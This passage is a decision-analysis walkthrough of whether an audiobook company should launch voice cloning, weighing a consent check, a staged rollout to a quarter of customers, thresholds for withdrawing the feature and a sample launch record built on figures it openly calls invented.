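The choice depends most on the second guess. A weak check would let through 90% of the harm, well above the 65% at which the company should restrict cloning to vetted businesses. Consumer Reports' experience with Resemble AI shows that a weak check is a realistic possibility. The company can measure how much harm the check lets through before it offers cloning to everybody.

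### What the eight-week test is worth

A test is worth paying for only if its result could change what the company does. If the check works, the company will offer own-voice cloning, as it would have without the test. If the check is weak, own-voice cloning loses $30,000 a year, while serving only vetted businesses gains $120,000, so the test would be worth $150,000 a year. The check has a 25% chance of being weak, so the test is worth $37,500 a year on average, or about $3,100 a month.

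The delay costs more than that at first. Own-voice cloning is worth $330,000 a year on average, so eight weeks without it cost about $51,000. The company would need about 16 months of better decisions after the test to recover this. The delay therefore pays for itself only if the company, after launching on time, would take more than about 18 months to discover that its check was weak.

But testers can attack the consent check while customers use the feature. The company then gets the test result in eight weeks and keeps some of the benefit in the meantime. Who should have cloning during those eight weeks depends on how much harm an open launch would do in a year.

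| Added harm of an open launch | Who should have cloning while the check is untested |
| --- | --- |
| Below $243,000 | Everyone, with any voice |
| $243,000 to $1.44 million | All customers, with their own voices |
| $1.44 million to $3 million | Vetted businesses |
| Above $3 million | Nobody |

The table also works for people who accept the $600,000 but think harm to strangers should count for more than benefits to customers. Someone who weighs that harm three times as heavily would look up $1.8 million and start with vetted businesses, while someone who weighs it six times as heavily would wait.

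By the company's guess, all customers should get own-voice cloning on the planned date, but the company decides to start with a random quarter of them. This gives up about $38,000 of expected value over eight weeks, but it limits the damage if the harm is many times larger than expected or takes one of the forms the company didn't price. The company can't tell from the arithmetic whether that is a good trade, but a quarter of the customers is also enough to learn from, as the earlier staged-rollout example showed.

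The company also needs to decide what level of misuse would lead it to withdraw the feature. By its guesses, releasing the feature to a quarter of customers for eight weeks would lead to about one scam if the check works and about ten if it is weak. If the company learns of one in five scams (also an invented figure), it has a 21% chance of learning of at least one when the check works and an 87% chance when it is weak. A confirmed case would therefore raise the probability that the check is weak from 25% to 59%.

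On these figures, about 57% of the harm would then get through, just short of the 65% at which the choice changes. But switching cloning off for that group would cost only about $1,000 a week, so the company decides to do that after the first confirmed loss and wait for the testers' result.

### Where each side would object

A supporter of early release would say that the company is paying to prevent fraud that would mostly happen anyway, because free and cheap voice cloners are already on the market. The FBI's figure suggests that the $600,000 estimate is too high, and if the true amount is under $243,000, the consent check does more harm than good. The check also shuts out some people who have lost their speech. Given the evidence about family scams, this is the best objection. But even if it is right, the check costs little, and the company can loosen its rules later more easily than it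 can tighten them.

People who want to hold the feature until it passes a test would object that the company is experimenting on families who never agreed to take part. By the company's own guesses, the release will cause about two more families to lose money in the first eight weeks, or about five if the check is weak. A delay would spare them and would cost about $13,000, the value of offering cloning to a quarter of the company's customers for that time. Anyone who finds that price low should choose the delay. The table is no reason for them to reconsider, because it counts a victim's dollar and a customer's dollar equally.

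Supporters of access tiers can point out that OpenAI and Microsoft, with far more staff to catch abusers, both restrict cloning to approved customers. They may do so because they expect more harm than the audiobook company does. But the voices they clone also serve many purposes, whereas an audiobook program can limit what it produces. The two options would be equal if publishers accounted for about 60% of the benefit instead of 30%, and vetted access would be better if their share were higher still.

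Someone who would drop cloning may reject the whole comparison because it offsets other people's losses with authors' savings. They could also argue that the company has overstated the benefit. OpenAI's customers can design a voice by describing it, and many authors might be content with that. If this halved the benefit of cloning, the net value of own-voice cloning would fall from $330,000 to $50,000. Harm only 28% higher than expected would then wipe out the rest. The company could test this cheaply by offering designed voices to authors on its waiting list and counting how many still want their own.

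### The launch record

The company writes its decision on one page before launch and gives a copy to someone outside the company. Every entry is invented.

| Entry | What the company writes |
| --- | --- |
| Decision | Release stock voices to everyone on January 11, 2027. Release own-voice cloning to a random 25% of customers on the same day. |
| Owner | The head of customer protection, who didn't work on the feature and has no bonus tied to the launch. The duty manager can switch cloning off at any hour without asking. |
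| Reason | Expected net value of $330,000 a year for a full own-voice release. The least certain guess that we can test is that 30% of the harm gets past the consent check. |
| Limits | The speaker reads a random sentence live. Three failed checks lock the account. Two new voices a month. A payment card on file. Cloning in our own app only. No explicit passages in cloned voices. A one-day hold on each new voice's first recordings. |
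| Test during release | Outside testers make 59 varied attempts to clone volunteers' voices without consent. The check passes if none succeeds and if at least 190 of 200 honest authors get through on the first day. |
| Measures watched | Confirmed impersonations; hours from a report to the end of the misuse; reports from people who aren't customers; honest authors locked out. The owner sees all four every Monday. |
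| Withdrawal level | One confirmed victim who lost money, one faked recording used to discredit someone, or one successful clone in the outside test. Cloning then stops for everyone within an hour, including voices already made. |
| After withdrawal | Authors keep their finished chapters and can continue in a stock voice. Cloning returns only after a repair passes a new test using attacks the engineers haven't seen. If it fails again, only vetted publishers get cloning. |
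| What doesn't change these rules | A competitor's launch, a missed sales target or the money already spent. The owner can tighten the rules at any time but can't loosen them before the review. |
| Date of review | March 8, 2027. The owner extends cloning to all customers, restricts it to vetted publishers or ends it. If nobody decides that day, cloning stops until somebody does. |
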